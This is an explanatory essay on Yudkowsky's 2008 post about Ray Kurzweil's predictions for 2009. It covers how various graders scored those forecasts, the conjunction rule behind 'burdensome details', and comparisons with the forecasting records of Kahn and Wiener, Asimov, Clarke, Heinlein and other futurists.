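# Yudkowsky's "Disappointment in the Future": Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 and the track record of futurists

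## What Yudkowsky's 2008 post says

On 1 December 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence (AI), published a short blog post titled *Disappointment in the Future*. The post reproduced 31 predictions about 2009 that the American inventor Ray Kurzweil had made ten years earlier. Yudkowsky remarked that they were not turning out well and added a few sentences about the lesson he wanted readers to draw.

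Kurzweil had made the predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which has forecasts for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He based them on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. As he described it in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), the price-performance and capacity of information technologies grow exponentially, and when one technology reaches its limits, as the vacuum tube did in the 1950s, another replaces it and the growth continues.

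### The debate around the post

At the time, Yudkowsky was arguing with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, about how suddenly advanced AI might arrive. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts they traded through late 2008. FOOM is their word for a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities as it improves itself. Yudkowsky meant a rise over weeks or hours, not years or decades, and he expected it to happen in one place rather than across the whole economy. For example, if programmers ask an AI to find a better way of storing and retrieving memories, and the AI itself runs on the old way, it can install the improvement and use its better mind to look for the next one.

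On 30 November, in a post called "Stuck In Throat", Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's position and explained why he found it hard to accept. He objected that an AI that doubled its abilities in an hour would be growing far out of proportion to earlier growth rates and to anything that prior trends suggested. Yudkowsky published the Kurzweil post the next day. Hanson then published "I Heart Cyc", in which he defended Douglas Lenat's project of entering common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. He argued that if knowledge matters more than design, a sudden leap through better design becomes less plausible. Neither of Hanson's posts is about Kurzweil, and Yudkowsky did not explain why he thought it was the right time for his list.

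### The list

He did not take the predictions from the book. He found them on the ImmInst forum, a discussion site for people interested in life extension that later took the name Longecity. A user called "forever freedom" had posted them there in July 2007 under the heading "My Disappointment at the Future", which *Disappointment in the Future* echoes in its title. Among the 31 are these:

- People wear computers in their clothing and jewellery, typically a dozen or more each, all networked together.
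- Dictation software produces most written text.
- Teaching software gives students basic reading and mathematics as readily as human teachers do, according to recent and controversial studies.
- A caller speaks English into the telephone and a friend in Japan hears Japanese.
- At least half of all transactions take place online.
- On long-distance "intelligent" roads, cars lock on to sensors in the highway and the driver sits back.
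- A neo-Luddite movement is growing.

Yudkowsky marked none of the items right or wrong and gave no tally. With 2009 still to come, he said only that it was "not looking good". Commenters who counted the correct predictions got totals ranging from 2 out of 31 to most of the list. Kurzweil later credited himself with 127 correct predictions out of 147.

Kurzweil counts 147 predictions for 2009 in the book, under headings that include warfare and the arts, but the forum list has nothing on either subject. The wording of the predictions is also open to dispute. One line says that most portable computers lack keyboards. When a critic called that prediction false, Kurzweil replied that it concerns devices that make phone calls, give directions and monitor the body, a much wider class than laptops. The lines just before it on the forum list support him, since they describe computers as small as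 rings and pins that monitor the body and give directions. The predictions about dictation and self-driving roads were still wrong, but a second-hand selection of such loosely worded predictions is a poor basis for calculating what percentage came true.

### The argument

Yudkowsky begins by arguing that people produce visions of the future as entertainment, to be consumed the same day. A television station that interviews a pundit does not bother to show what the pundit predicted three years ago, he writes, because nobody is watching for that. He had made the point at more length in April 2007, in *Futuristic Predictions as Consumable Goods*, using the example of the columnist Thomas Friedman. On eight occasions from 2003 to 2007, Friedman wrote that the coming half-year would be decisive for Iraq. Each time, the prediction was equally effective at giving readers a feeling of hope or dread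 in the present. One commenter on the 2008 post added that publishers pick the most exciting of many would-be prophets, so the predictions that reach the public come from the extreme end of the range.

The description fits Kurzweil rather badly. Kurzweil says he makes forecasts to time his own inventions, since inventions mostly fail because of bad timing. Yudkowsky (2006) had also defended him two years earlier in a mailing-list message, *Re: Anti-singularity spam*, which distinguished him from the people who supply newspapers with quotations and called him a serious, honest futurist who does his best to justify his predictions. Yudkowsky's largest criticism was that Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, contained far too many details to be true.

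The 2008 post makes the same complaint. Yudkowsky wants people who read the list to ask, "Where are you pulling all these burdensome details from, anyway?" He does not want them to conclude that technological progress is naturally slow. He also thinks that readers who laugh at Kurzweil and offer a different vision of the future have missed the point, since forming true beliefs about the future takes far more work than that and the necessary information is often unobtainable.

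The first disclaimer mattered in the debate with Hanson, because anyone who thinks progress is naturally slow has a reason to doubt FOOM. One commenter argued that engineering problems cause more friction than people expect, so those who worry about a sudden takeoff should remember the modest fate of Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program.

Later events can help distinguish between the two diagnoses. If Kurzweil was wrong about speed, his predictions should come true late but roughly as he described them. If he was wrong about detail, many should never come true in that form, because something else met the same need. Each diagnosis has some support. When the post ran again in 2012, a commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Disappointment in the Future* was surprised at how many of the items untrue in 2009 were coming true. But by 2008 the iPhone had already removed the physical keyboard from a portable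 computer without replacing it with speech.

The post hardly discusses trend extrapolation, which is forecasting by assuming that a measured quantity will keep changing as it has so far. Yudkowsky does not mention the law of accelerating returns or ask whether Kurzweil's curves for computing held up. A commenter came closer, saying that Kurzweil had the gist of the trends in electronics right and should have stated only those. Trend extrapolation matters to the surrounding debate because Hanson doubted FOOM in large part for breaking with prior trends. How much that objection should count depends on how well such trends have predicted things before.

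### Why details cost probability

The phrase "burdensome details" comes from an earlier essay, Yudkowsky (2007), in *Burdensome Details*. It names specifics that make a forecast more vivid but less probable, since each one must also come true. The underlying rule is elementary. For any two events,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A),

because the second factor cannot exceed 1. People break the rule all the same. In a 1982 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave the higher figures. The explanation in *Burdensome Details* is that people judge how typical a story sounds,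 so that a plausible part makes up for an implausible one and the two "average out". Improbabilities ought to accumulate.

Some readers of the essay doubted that the forecasters had been foolish. Nick Tarleton commented that the mention of Poland might have given the second group new information: if nobody had thought of an invasion, hearing of it could reasonably raise the estimate. That is a fair defence of the individuals, but the two groups' figures still cannot both be right. Yudkowsky also describes a betting experiment whose result is harder to defend. Students bet on which sequence of colours would turn up in twenty rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. Of 125 students, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence contains the shorter and so cannot turn up without it.

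One of the 31 predictions shows how adding details makes a prediction less likely to come true. It has five parts: students of all ages have a computer, the computer is very thin and soft, it weighs less than a pound, students use it mainly by voice and with a pointer like a pencil, and they create most text by speaking. If each part had an 80% chance, which is generous, and the parts were independent, the chance of all five coming true would be 0.8^5, or about 33%. For the whole prediction to have an 80% chance, each part would need about 96%.

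These numbers are illustrative, since Kurzweil gave no probabilities. The parts are also not independent. A student who controls a computer by voice will probably dictate to it as well, and a very thin computer will probably be light. If the second part of each pair has a 95% chance once the first has come true, the total rises to about 46%. If all five parts always came true or failed together, the total would be 80%. It could never exceed the probability of the least likely part. Correlation could also lower the total below 33%, for example if soft, thin hardware were too expensive for students of all ages to own.

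A commenter called Karo noticed that many of the failed predictions in *Disappointment in the Future* depended on speech recognition. At least six of the 31 items, including dictation, the translating telephone and captioning devices for deaf people, need a machine that understands speech, so their failures are closer to one mistake than to six separate ones.

The rule can explain only so much. Kurzweil did not claim that all 31 items would come true together, so it would be unfair to multiply their probabilities together. *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, a reply to Yudkowsky's 2006 message, argued that the charge of conjunction fallacy applies only to arguments that strictly depend on the probability of a conjunction. "Dictation produces most text" is a single claim, but a single claim can still select one of several alternatives. Dictation is one way of doing without a keyboard, so this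 claim must be less probable than "most people will stop typing on keyboards", just as, in Yudkowsky's example, "someone will create AI by reverse-engineering the human brain" is less probable than "someone will create AI".

Yudkowsky himself came to distrust careless multiplication of probabilities. In a later post he named the Multiple-Stage Fallacy, using the statistician Nate Silver as his example. In August 2015 Silver described six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and put his chance of success at 2%. Trump won it. Six stages at even odds multiply to about 1.6%, and anyone who divides an event into enough stages, without raising the later odds to reflect success in the earlier ones, can make almost anything look hopeless. The same mistake could easily make FOOM look hopeless, because it also involves several stages. As Hanson summarised it in "Stuck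 In Throat", an AI makes itself smarter, passes from well below human level to well above it in under a week, goes unnoticed while it is still stupid, and then takes over the world.

A commenter named Richard offered a different defence of detail. He argued that most elaborate scenarios are meant to convey that something like this will happen, rather than to be taken literally, and that many people need a concrete case before they can grasp an abstract claim. This may be true of novels, but it is hard to apply to Kurzweil, who graded his predictions for 2009 one by one.

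### Objections in the comments

The most obvious complaint was that Yudkowsky had judged too soon, with thirteen months left before the end of 2009. Several commenters thought this mattered more than usual because Kurzweil believes in exponential growth. One reasoned that if 90% of the progress comes in the last 10% of the time, the list of predictions looked "surprisingly doable".

The last year of a decade would supply 90% of the decade's growth only if the quantity grew tenfold every year. Another commenter put the growth of computing power at a thousandfold per decade, or one doubling a year. At that rate, the last year supplies about half of the growth. If the quantity doubles every two years, the last year supplies about 30%. Much of the list is also about what people commonly do, and a faster chip in 2009 would not by itself have led most people to dictate their letters.

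Kurzweil had a better answer on timing. He wrote in 2010 that he had specified his predictions by decade rather than by year, so he counted those that were only a few years away as "essentially correct". This is reasonable for judging whether he saw where technology was going. It is less useful to someone who wanted to know what 2009 would be like, and it is hard to reconcile with his own remark that inventors fail by being too early or too late.

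Hanson agreed that the list would not look good for Kurzweil. He thought it very important to check such records and suggested marking each item with a tick or a cross. But in a second comment, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he objected that scoring forecasts properly requires a probability for each item and another forecast of the same things for comparison. Without these, readers can only guess how confident Kurzweil was and what anyone else would have predicted in 1999.

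The conjunction rule behind Yudkowsky's lesson is a theorem, so it would hold even if all 31 predictions had come true. Showing that Kurzweil ignored it would require evidence that he was too confident in his details, and the list contains none. If he had privately given the students' computers a 30% chance, their failure to appear would hardly count against him.

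## How Kurzweil's predictions were graded

Several people have graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, with hit rates (the share of predictions judged true) ranging from 6% to 94%. Commenters on *Disappointment in the Future* graded them first, using the 31 items on the forum list. Kurzweil graded himself twice in 2010. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, graded ten paragraphs he had drawn at random from the book. *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports his larger study, in which volunteers did the grading.

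| Grader | Predictions graded | Judged true |
|---|---|---|
| A commenter, reading strictly | 31 | 2 (6%) |
| The same commenter, reading generously | 31 | 9 (29%) |
| A second commenter, using half points | 31 | 11 (35%) |
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 | 102 (94%) |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 127 (86%) |
| Armstrong, 2012 | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 | 42% of assessments |
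| A second group of volunteers, 2013 | 171 | 30% of assessments |

These figures count "weakly true" and "essentially correct" as true. The programmer Dan Luu later arrived at 7% in *Futurist predictions*. Most of the graders assessed the same chapter and the same decade, so their results differ largely because they had different standards for calling a prediction true.

### Technology that worked but few people used

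One source of disagreement is the difference between whether a technology can be made to work and whether people commonly use it. The second commenter in the table graded the two separately and found that six of seven purely technical predictions had come true, but only five of the 24 that also depended on how people would behave. In 12 of 18 failures, the technology worked but Kurzweil had misjudged what people would do with it. Nearly all the remaining failures involved speech recognition.

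Another commenter thought that most of the predictions on the list had faced no technological barrier even in 1999, and that the obstacles were price and usefulness. For example, anyone could buy very accurate dictation software by 2008, but most people still found a keyboard more convenient for everyday tasks.

Kurzweil gave himself some credit in such cases. He had predicted that deaf people would commonly use portable machines that display what others are saying. He marked this "partially correct" because the software existed, although the company selling it had not yet marketed it to deaf people. He gave his dictation prediction the same mark, even though he accepted that most text was not dictated. Armstrong marked that prediction false.

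### How Kurzweil graded himself

In his October 2010 grading, Kurzweil counted 115 predictions as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. Many of the favourable marks are easy to accept. For example, telephones had become mainly wireless and portable computers much lighter. Other favourable marks depend on an unusual reading of the predictions.

Kurzweil had predicted that people would typically have "at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies". To grade this, he imagined someone at a desk with a phone, camera, music player and headset in their pockets, and a notebook computer and printer in front of them. Many of these devices contain more than one processor, so he put the total at close to a dozen. He also counted each core of a chip as a computer, and said that multi-core chips would soon push the total higher. A reader of *Assessing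 Kurzweil* objected that a multi-core processor is still one computer. The objection seems right, and few people in 1999 would have expected a printer to count as something around their bodies.

Kurzweil also predicted that the average household would have more than a hundred computers. He put the number at about 30 in the average home and about three dozen in a car, or 66 in total. A household with two cars would have about a hundred, and he marked the prediction "essentially correct". He also marked as correct his prediction that "at least half of all transactions are conducted on-line", relying largely on financial markets, where currency trading alone exceeded $3 trillion a day. That is a legitimate way to count transactions by value, but the prediction would have misled a reader about 2009 if they thought it referred to shopping.

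Kurzweil made some of his predictions come true himself. He forecast palm-sized machines that read print aloud to blind people, and his company brought one to market in 2008. The prediction deserves to be counted as correct, but it is better evidence that he understood his own field than that he could foresee what other people would build. He also had a commercial interest in a good score. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* noted that his enterprises, including a university that sells executive courses, depend on the credibility of his vision.

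Kurzweil's complaints about his critics still have some force. He said they picked out the misses, as when one listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and left out nearly all the rest. The complaint also applies to the forum list, but it cannot explain Armstrong's results, because Armstrong chose his ten paragraphs at random and his volunteers worked from the whole chapter.

Kurzweil also argued that his vision of the future would still be essentially correct if his predictions came true a few years late, because his critics had expected them to take decades or centuries, or never to happen. This would apply, for example, if a computer passed for human in conversation in 2033 instead of 2029.

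The argument works better for some predictions than for others, and one about supercomputers shows how the two sides judged errors differently. Kurzweil had predicted a computer that could perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. A critic called this "wildly, laughably wrong". Kurzweil replied that it was only a few years off, because IBM was building such a machine, Sequoia, to start work in 2012. But Sequoia was to be nearly eight times as fast as the fastest computer of late 2010. When computing speed grows this quickly, an error of three years is also an error of a factor of eight or more. How much that matters depends on whether someone wanted to know roughly when the machine would arrive or how much computing power they would have in 2009.

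### One prediction or two

The graders disagreed on how many predictions there were. Armstrong counted 63 paragraphs in the chapter on 2009 and later divided it into 172 statements, while Kurzweil counted 147 predictions. How the predictions are divided affects the score. For example, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. He got one of two right if these count as separate predictions, but none right if they count as one.

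The 2013 study split Kurzweil's sentence about intelligent highways and local roads into two statements. One volunteer, who had marked the first false and the second true, wondered why the second counted at all, since it seemed trivial. Another reader defended the split because the sentence asserts both things and either could be true without the other. A third thought the second statement only clarified the first. The more serious problem is that almost anyone could have predicted that local roads would stay as they were, yet a simple count gives that claim the same weight as the one about intelligent highways.

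Kurzweil graded his forecast about roads as a single prediction and marked it wrong, though splitting it would have earned him an easy point. Elsewhere he split sentences to his advantage. He wrote that games would surround the player with sights and sounds, but that a satisfactory touch environment would not yet be available. He counted this as two predictions and marked both correct, so he earned a separate point for saying what games would lack.

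A commenter pointed out that splitting predictions inconsistently can distort a score even when every mark is fair. Suppose a forecaster makes ten groups of four predictions, and the last three in each group can come true only if the first does. If five groups come true completely and five fail completely, the hit rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%. If the forecaster counts each successful group as four hits but each failed group as one miss, the rate becomes 20 out of 25, or 80%. Nobody has shown that Kurzweil did this throughout, but anyone who grades their own predictions can easily do it without noticing.

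Graders can also be strict or lenient about predictions with several parts. One reader graded the same ten paragraphs as Armstrong but required every part to be basically right, as the conjunction rule suggests, and passed only one or two. The reader and Armstrong disagreed, for example, about the prediction that cables would be disappearing and that mice, displays and printers would communicate by short-distance wireless. The reader marked it false because the wired versions were still more common, while Armstrong called it weakly true. Kurzweil marked it correct, noting that "disappearing" does not mean "already gone".

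### How much ten paragraphs can show

Armstrong judged five of his ten paragraphs true or weakly true and four false or weakly false. He could not classify the remaining one, in which Kurzweil predicted that the size of the underclass would appear stable. Income inequality had grown, but more people were graduating, so the underclass had grown by one measure and shrunk by another. Kurzweil used the poverty rate, which fell from an average of 13.75% in the 1990s to 12.52% in the 2000s, and marked the prediction correct.

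From these ten verdicts, Armstrong estimated the share of all the paragraphs that were true. Call this share p. Before looking at any of them, he treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The chance of drawing five true paragraphs and four false ones is then proportional to

p^5(1 − p)^4.

He treated the unclassifiable paragraph as equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, the expression gains a factor of p, and if it is false, a factor of 1 − p. Adding the two cases gives

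p^6(1 − p)^4 + p^5(1 − p)^5 = p^5(1 − p)^4 × [p + (1 − p)] = p^5(1 − p)^4,

so the undecided paragraph drops out. With a uniform prior, this expression also gives the shape of the probability distribution for p after the ten verdicts. Its mean is (5 + 1)/(5 + 4 + 2) = 6/11, or about 55%.

The estimate is very uncertain because the sample is so small. There is a 95% chance that p lies between about 26% and 81%. Kurzweil's 86% is above that range, near the 99th percentile, so p has less than a 1% chance of being higher. Armstrong then changed one doubtful verdict from false to true, which moved Kurzweil's figure to the 96th percentile. Also counting the underclass prediction as true moved it only to about the 95th.

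Several of the predictions depend on speech recognition. This hardly affects the estimate of what share of the chapter was true, because Armstrong drew the paragraphs at random, but it would matter to anyone using the result to predict how accurate Kurzweil's next book will be.

A bigger weakness is that the calculation accounts for chance in which paragraphs were drawn but not for disagreement about how to grade them. Replacing Armstrong's five passes with the stricter reader's one or two would probably change the answer far more than drawing ten different paragraphs would. The calculation therefore shows that Kurzweil could hardly have reached 86% if he had graded by Armstrong's standards, but it does not prove that he was overconfident when he wrote the book.

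### The volunteers

For the 2013 study, Armstrong recruited volunteers on the discussion site Less Wrong and on a Reddit forum about the future. Eighteen people offered to help, and nine did. As *Assessing Kurzweil* explains, each received the 172 statements in a different random order and rated as many as they liked on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Together they made 531 assessments.

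Armstrong gave Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 until the end of 2011 to come true, because he thought that many of them had been forced into a ten-year format. Volunteers were instructed to ask whether somebody in 1999 who believed a prediction could have profited from it, and not to call an ambiguous statement true just to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt. They were also told not to penalise trivial predictions, so "computers will get faster" would count as true.

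The volunteers judged 42% of the statements they assessed to be true or weakly true and 46% to be false or weakly false, and could not decide about the rest. One volunteer rated all 172 statements, supplying nearly a third of the assessments, but giving each volunteer equal weight changed the results very little. A second group, working through Youtopia, a website that awarded points for volunteer work, was harsher, rating 30% true and 57% false. This group made only 204 assessments and could choose which statements to rate, so the first group's figures deserve more weight.

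Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh later called the predictions surprisingly good, and Kurzweil's own assessment of them very inaccurate, in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). The second judgement has better support than the first. Armstrong had argued that even a 30% hit rate was much better than chance, because a specific prediction can fail in many more ways than it can come true. But the predictions were too varied and ambiguous for anyone to calculate how many would have come true by chance. A forecaster can also raise a hit rate by adding safe predictions, which are hard to identify in hindsight.

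The volunteers may have wrongly marked some predictions false because they didn't know about products that already existed in 2011. One commenter suggested testing this by showing them Kurzweil's evidence and counting how many marks they changed. Another reader proposed giving some graders the opposite of each prediction, such as "cables are not disappearing". If most people accepted both versions, the wording was too vague to grade. Armstrong's study included neither check.

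### The forecasts for 2019

In 2020 Armstrong organised a grading of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019. He divided them into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments. They marked 12% true, 12% weakly true and 15% weakly false, and could not decide about 10%. A commenter put the share marked outright false at 50%, while Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* put it at 52%. The difference is probably due to rounding, since the other four figures leave about 51% and Armstrong wrote "more than half".

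Volunteers graded 24% of the predictions for 2019 as true or weakly true, down from 42% for 2009. Part of the drop may come from the grading rules. The instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* did not allow an extra two years for predictions to come true, although they let volunteers interpret ambiguous wording by intuition. But the failures suggest that the forecasts really were worse. Five statements were false according to every volunteer who assessed them, and all five were about virtual reality or simulated presence, such as a "fully convincing" environment of touch. The statement with the best marks was that the human underclass would still be an issue.

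Two of the predictions graded false came true within months. Kurzweil had predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, and this happened in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, which the volunteers had been told to ignore. One commenter observed that people could have held most of their classes and meetings online for about ten years already, but had not wanted to. Kurzweil was right about what the technology could do, but people did not use it that much until the pandemic.

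### What has arrived since

Many people have concluded that Kurzweil was right but early. A commenter on the 2020 results gave a 15% chance that he is always about ten years early and a 25% chance that everything takes twice as long as he expects. His forecasts for 2019 would come true around 2029 under the first hypothesis and 2039 under the second. The predictions he made in 1999 about 2009 would come true around 2019 under either.

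Some of the failed predictions came true at about that time. Kurzweil had predicted that a company in the north-western United States would be worth more than a trillion dollars. He meant Microsoft, which passed that mark in 2019. In the same year Google released a free phone app that shows deaf people a live transcription of speech. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* wrote in about 2020 that speech transcription and translation apps had become good enough for ordinary conversation only in the previous few years. The commenter doubted that anyone in 1999 could have predicted this by extending the trends in translation and speech software.

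Other delays were much shorter or longer. Kurzweil expected most purchases of music, books and games to involve no physical object by 2009, and by his account this became largely true in 2010. He marked his prediction of a translating telephone "essentially correct" because apps that translated speech existed in 2009, but Samsung, Google and Apple did not build live translation of phone calls into their own phones until the mid-2020s. No single correction, whether ten years or a factor of two, fits all of these delays.

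Driverless cars arrived in a different form from the one Kurzweil described. In 2010 he marked his prediction of intelligent roads "wrong (about ten years off)", and in 2020 Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona. His revised date was about right. But Waymo's cars navigate by their own sensors and maps, not by sensors in the highway. They also began on local streets, which Kurzweil had expected to stay conventional, and took ordinary passengers on to freeways only in late 2025. An investor who backed intelligent roads in 1999 because of his prediction would have lost money, even though cars now drive themselves.

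Kurzweil's prediction about dictation is the clearest example of one that has still not come true with more time. Speech recognition is now accurate and comes free with every phone, so the technical obstacle is gone, but most people still type most of what they write. Language models now also let them produce text without typing or dictating it. The prediction could still come true, but so could almost any prediction about technology that has no deadline. Armstrong noted that most of Kurzweil's forecasts would stay true once they became true, so his score should rise with time even if his timing was poor.

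## How other futurists' predictions turned out

Kurzweil's scores are hard to judge without knowing how other forecasters have done. Since 2002 several researchers and bloggers have graded other forecasters and found hit rates from 3% to 100%. Kurzweil looks ordinary for a futurist in some of these gradings, but in others nearly all futurists did very badly.

### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

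In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned forecaster, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) checked how many had arrived. Eight experts rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard.

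The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation lasting months and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. According to *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields.

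That looks bad for Kurzweil, who wrote mostly about computers and looked ahead less than a third as far. But a prediction of "pervasive business use of computers" can come true in many more ways than a prediction that people will dictate most of their text.

Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the forecasts for the foundation Open Philanthropy in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. He found the 45% hard to interpret because nobody had asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same 100 innovations were. He was more willing to conclude that Kahn and Wiener had been overconfident. They had written that a responsible person could be found who would call each innovation very likely, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates.

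This could mean they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to come true. It could also mean they gave most of the list a good chance, perhaps 65% to 90% each, in which case they should have expected at least about 60 successes.

Muehlhauser prefers the bolder reading because Kahn and Wiener next list 25 "less likely" innovations, which they call even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That range runs from odds of 1 to 5 (a probability of 1/6, or 17%) to odds of 5 to 1 (5/6, or 83%). If everything on the main list was likelier than everything on the shorter one, each of the 100 forecasts must have had a probability above 83%. The wording does not quite require that, since two lists can overlap and still differ on average. But 45 successes is too few on either reading. For comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of their answers to fairly hard general-knowledge questions tend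 to be right 70% to 80% of the time.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In 2022, Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, published the results of a larger study in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and sceptics often replied that people are bad at predicting the distant future. He therefore paid a consultancy, Arb Research, to check the record of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, grading only their nonfiction. He picked them because people call them the "Big Three" of the genre. Choosing them for this reason may not fully avoid favouring successful forecasters, since writers whose futures soon looked silly may have been less likely to stay famous.

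Arb collected 475 files, covering about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and searched them for predictions about technology. Its graders marked each prediction as right, wrong, or ambiguous (which included near misses). They also rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend behind it), with 3 meaning speculative but on trend. Karnofsky kept only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Most had no date, so Arb generally gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

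| Writer | All predictions | What technology could do | Technology's interaction with the economy or culture | Difficulty 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

These figures leave out the ambiguous cases and near misses. Karnofsky did not publish the column on the economy and culture, which is the total minus the predictions about what technology could do.

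All three writers were better at predicting what technology could do than how it would interact with the economy or culture, although the large gap in Asimov's accuracy rests on only 15 predictions about capabilities. A commenter found the same pattern in Kurzweil's list for 2009. *Futurism's Track Record*, an earlier blog post based on wide reading rather than a count, suggested that past futurists were far more accurate about feasibility than about timing, social consequences or which products would sell.

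In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use the screen of a telephone for "studying documents and photographs and reading passages from books". In the same year he wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the surface. Heinlein's correct predictions were often obvious, such as the absence of time travel. He also predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would have conquered it, so one of the two predictions was bound to be right.

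The graders rated each prediction's difficulty knowing what had happened, which is hard to avoid but could easily lead them to rate successful predictions as easier than they were. Once a technology is everywhere, it takes some effort to remember that it ever sounded absurd. Gavin Leech, who worked on the study, often smirked at a claim from the 1950s and then realised that it had come true under a different name.

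Karnofsky concluded that the record was "fine". He found Asimov impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein poor, but acknowledged that he had no benchmark and was judging by how hard the predictions seemed. He also distinguished overconfidence from a lack of foresight, since Kahn and Wiener could have been far too confident and still have made interesting predictions that were reasonably likely to be right.

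He thought people often get 40% to 50% of interesting predictions right. The evidence for that range is weaker than it seems. If every ambiguous case and near miss counts as a failure, Asimov's accuracy drops to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%. Two other reviews that Karnofsky mentions found overall accuracy of 76% and 37%.

Karnofsky argued that current forecasts about AI deserve more trust than Asimov's because the forecasters have spent far longer weighing evidence and have tried to state probabilities. Even if their forecasts were only as good as Asimov's, he thought, we should take seriously the idea that this could be the most important century. This is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks all long-range forecasting is worthless. But Asimov's 48% success rate on difficult predictions doesn't mean the next difficult prediction has a 48% chance of coming true. Phones with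 screens and a century transformed by AI are very different claims, even if a grader would rate both a 4 or a 5 for difficulty.

### Luu's lower scores

Luu reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year. To avoid choosing forecasters by their success, Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Several had made too few checkable predictions for a meaningful score. Of the rest, Kurzweil got 4 out of 59 predictions right (7%), the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, and the business author Patrick Dixon 8 out of 79 (10%).

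Because everyone on the list had done badly, Luu added some people remembered for being accurate. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 4.5 out of 9 (50%) on predictions he made in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years. The economist Bryan Caplan had won 23 out of 23 bets.

Luu's explanation is that the poor forecasters applied one or two big ideas to every subject, while the accurate ones knew their fields in detail and studied their own mistakes. Kaku, for example, attached great importance to quantum effects. He expected microprocessors to be obsolete by 2020 but fibre optics to survive, because he considered only fibre optics a quantum technology. Dixon correctly expected telephone lines to get cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. He had also predicted that mobile phones would replace landlines for most uses, which should have made him doubt that conclusion.

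The comparison cannot establish that explanation, because Luu chose the successful forecasters from memory, which Luu admits may have introduced several biases. In defence, Luu notes that Yegge's predictions remained accurate after Luu first noticed him. Yegge was also predicting moderate changes in his own industry, over a shorter period than Kaku or the science fiction writers, so his higher score may be due as much to easier questions as to his knowledge.

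Kaku predicted poorly even though he had interviewed more than 150 scientists. Luu also mentions Steve Ballmer, who said that the iPhone had no chance of a significant market share, despite having excellent information about the computer industry as head of Microsoft.

We can learn even less about how to foresee change from Caplan's perfect record. He mostly waits for someone to make a rash claim and bets against it. This wins bets, but, as Luu points out, it will never lead him to predict a big change until that change is already very likely. He also had some luck. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left a month after the deadline.

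Luu graded the futurists strictly and not always consistently. Dixon predicted that thousands of amateurs would broadcast over the internet from garages and bedrooms, and Luu marked this wrong because the real number was much larger. But Luu marked Dixon right for predicting that digital cameras would rival film by 2020, although this happened long before. Dixon underestimated the change in both cases. Giving him the extra point would raise his score only from 10% to 11%, so this kind of leniency would not bring his score close to Asimov's.

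### The dispute over the other gradings

Luu thought that Karnofsky had "rounded up" at several points. Karnofsky had left near misses out of the calculation instead of counting them as misses. Some of the predictions that Arb marked as right were hardly predictions. One was a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting, which no outcome could have proved false. Luu accepted that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would still score well above the futurists on Wikipedia's list after stricter grading.

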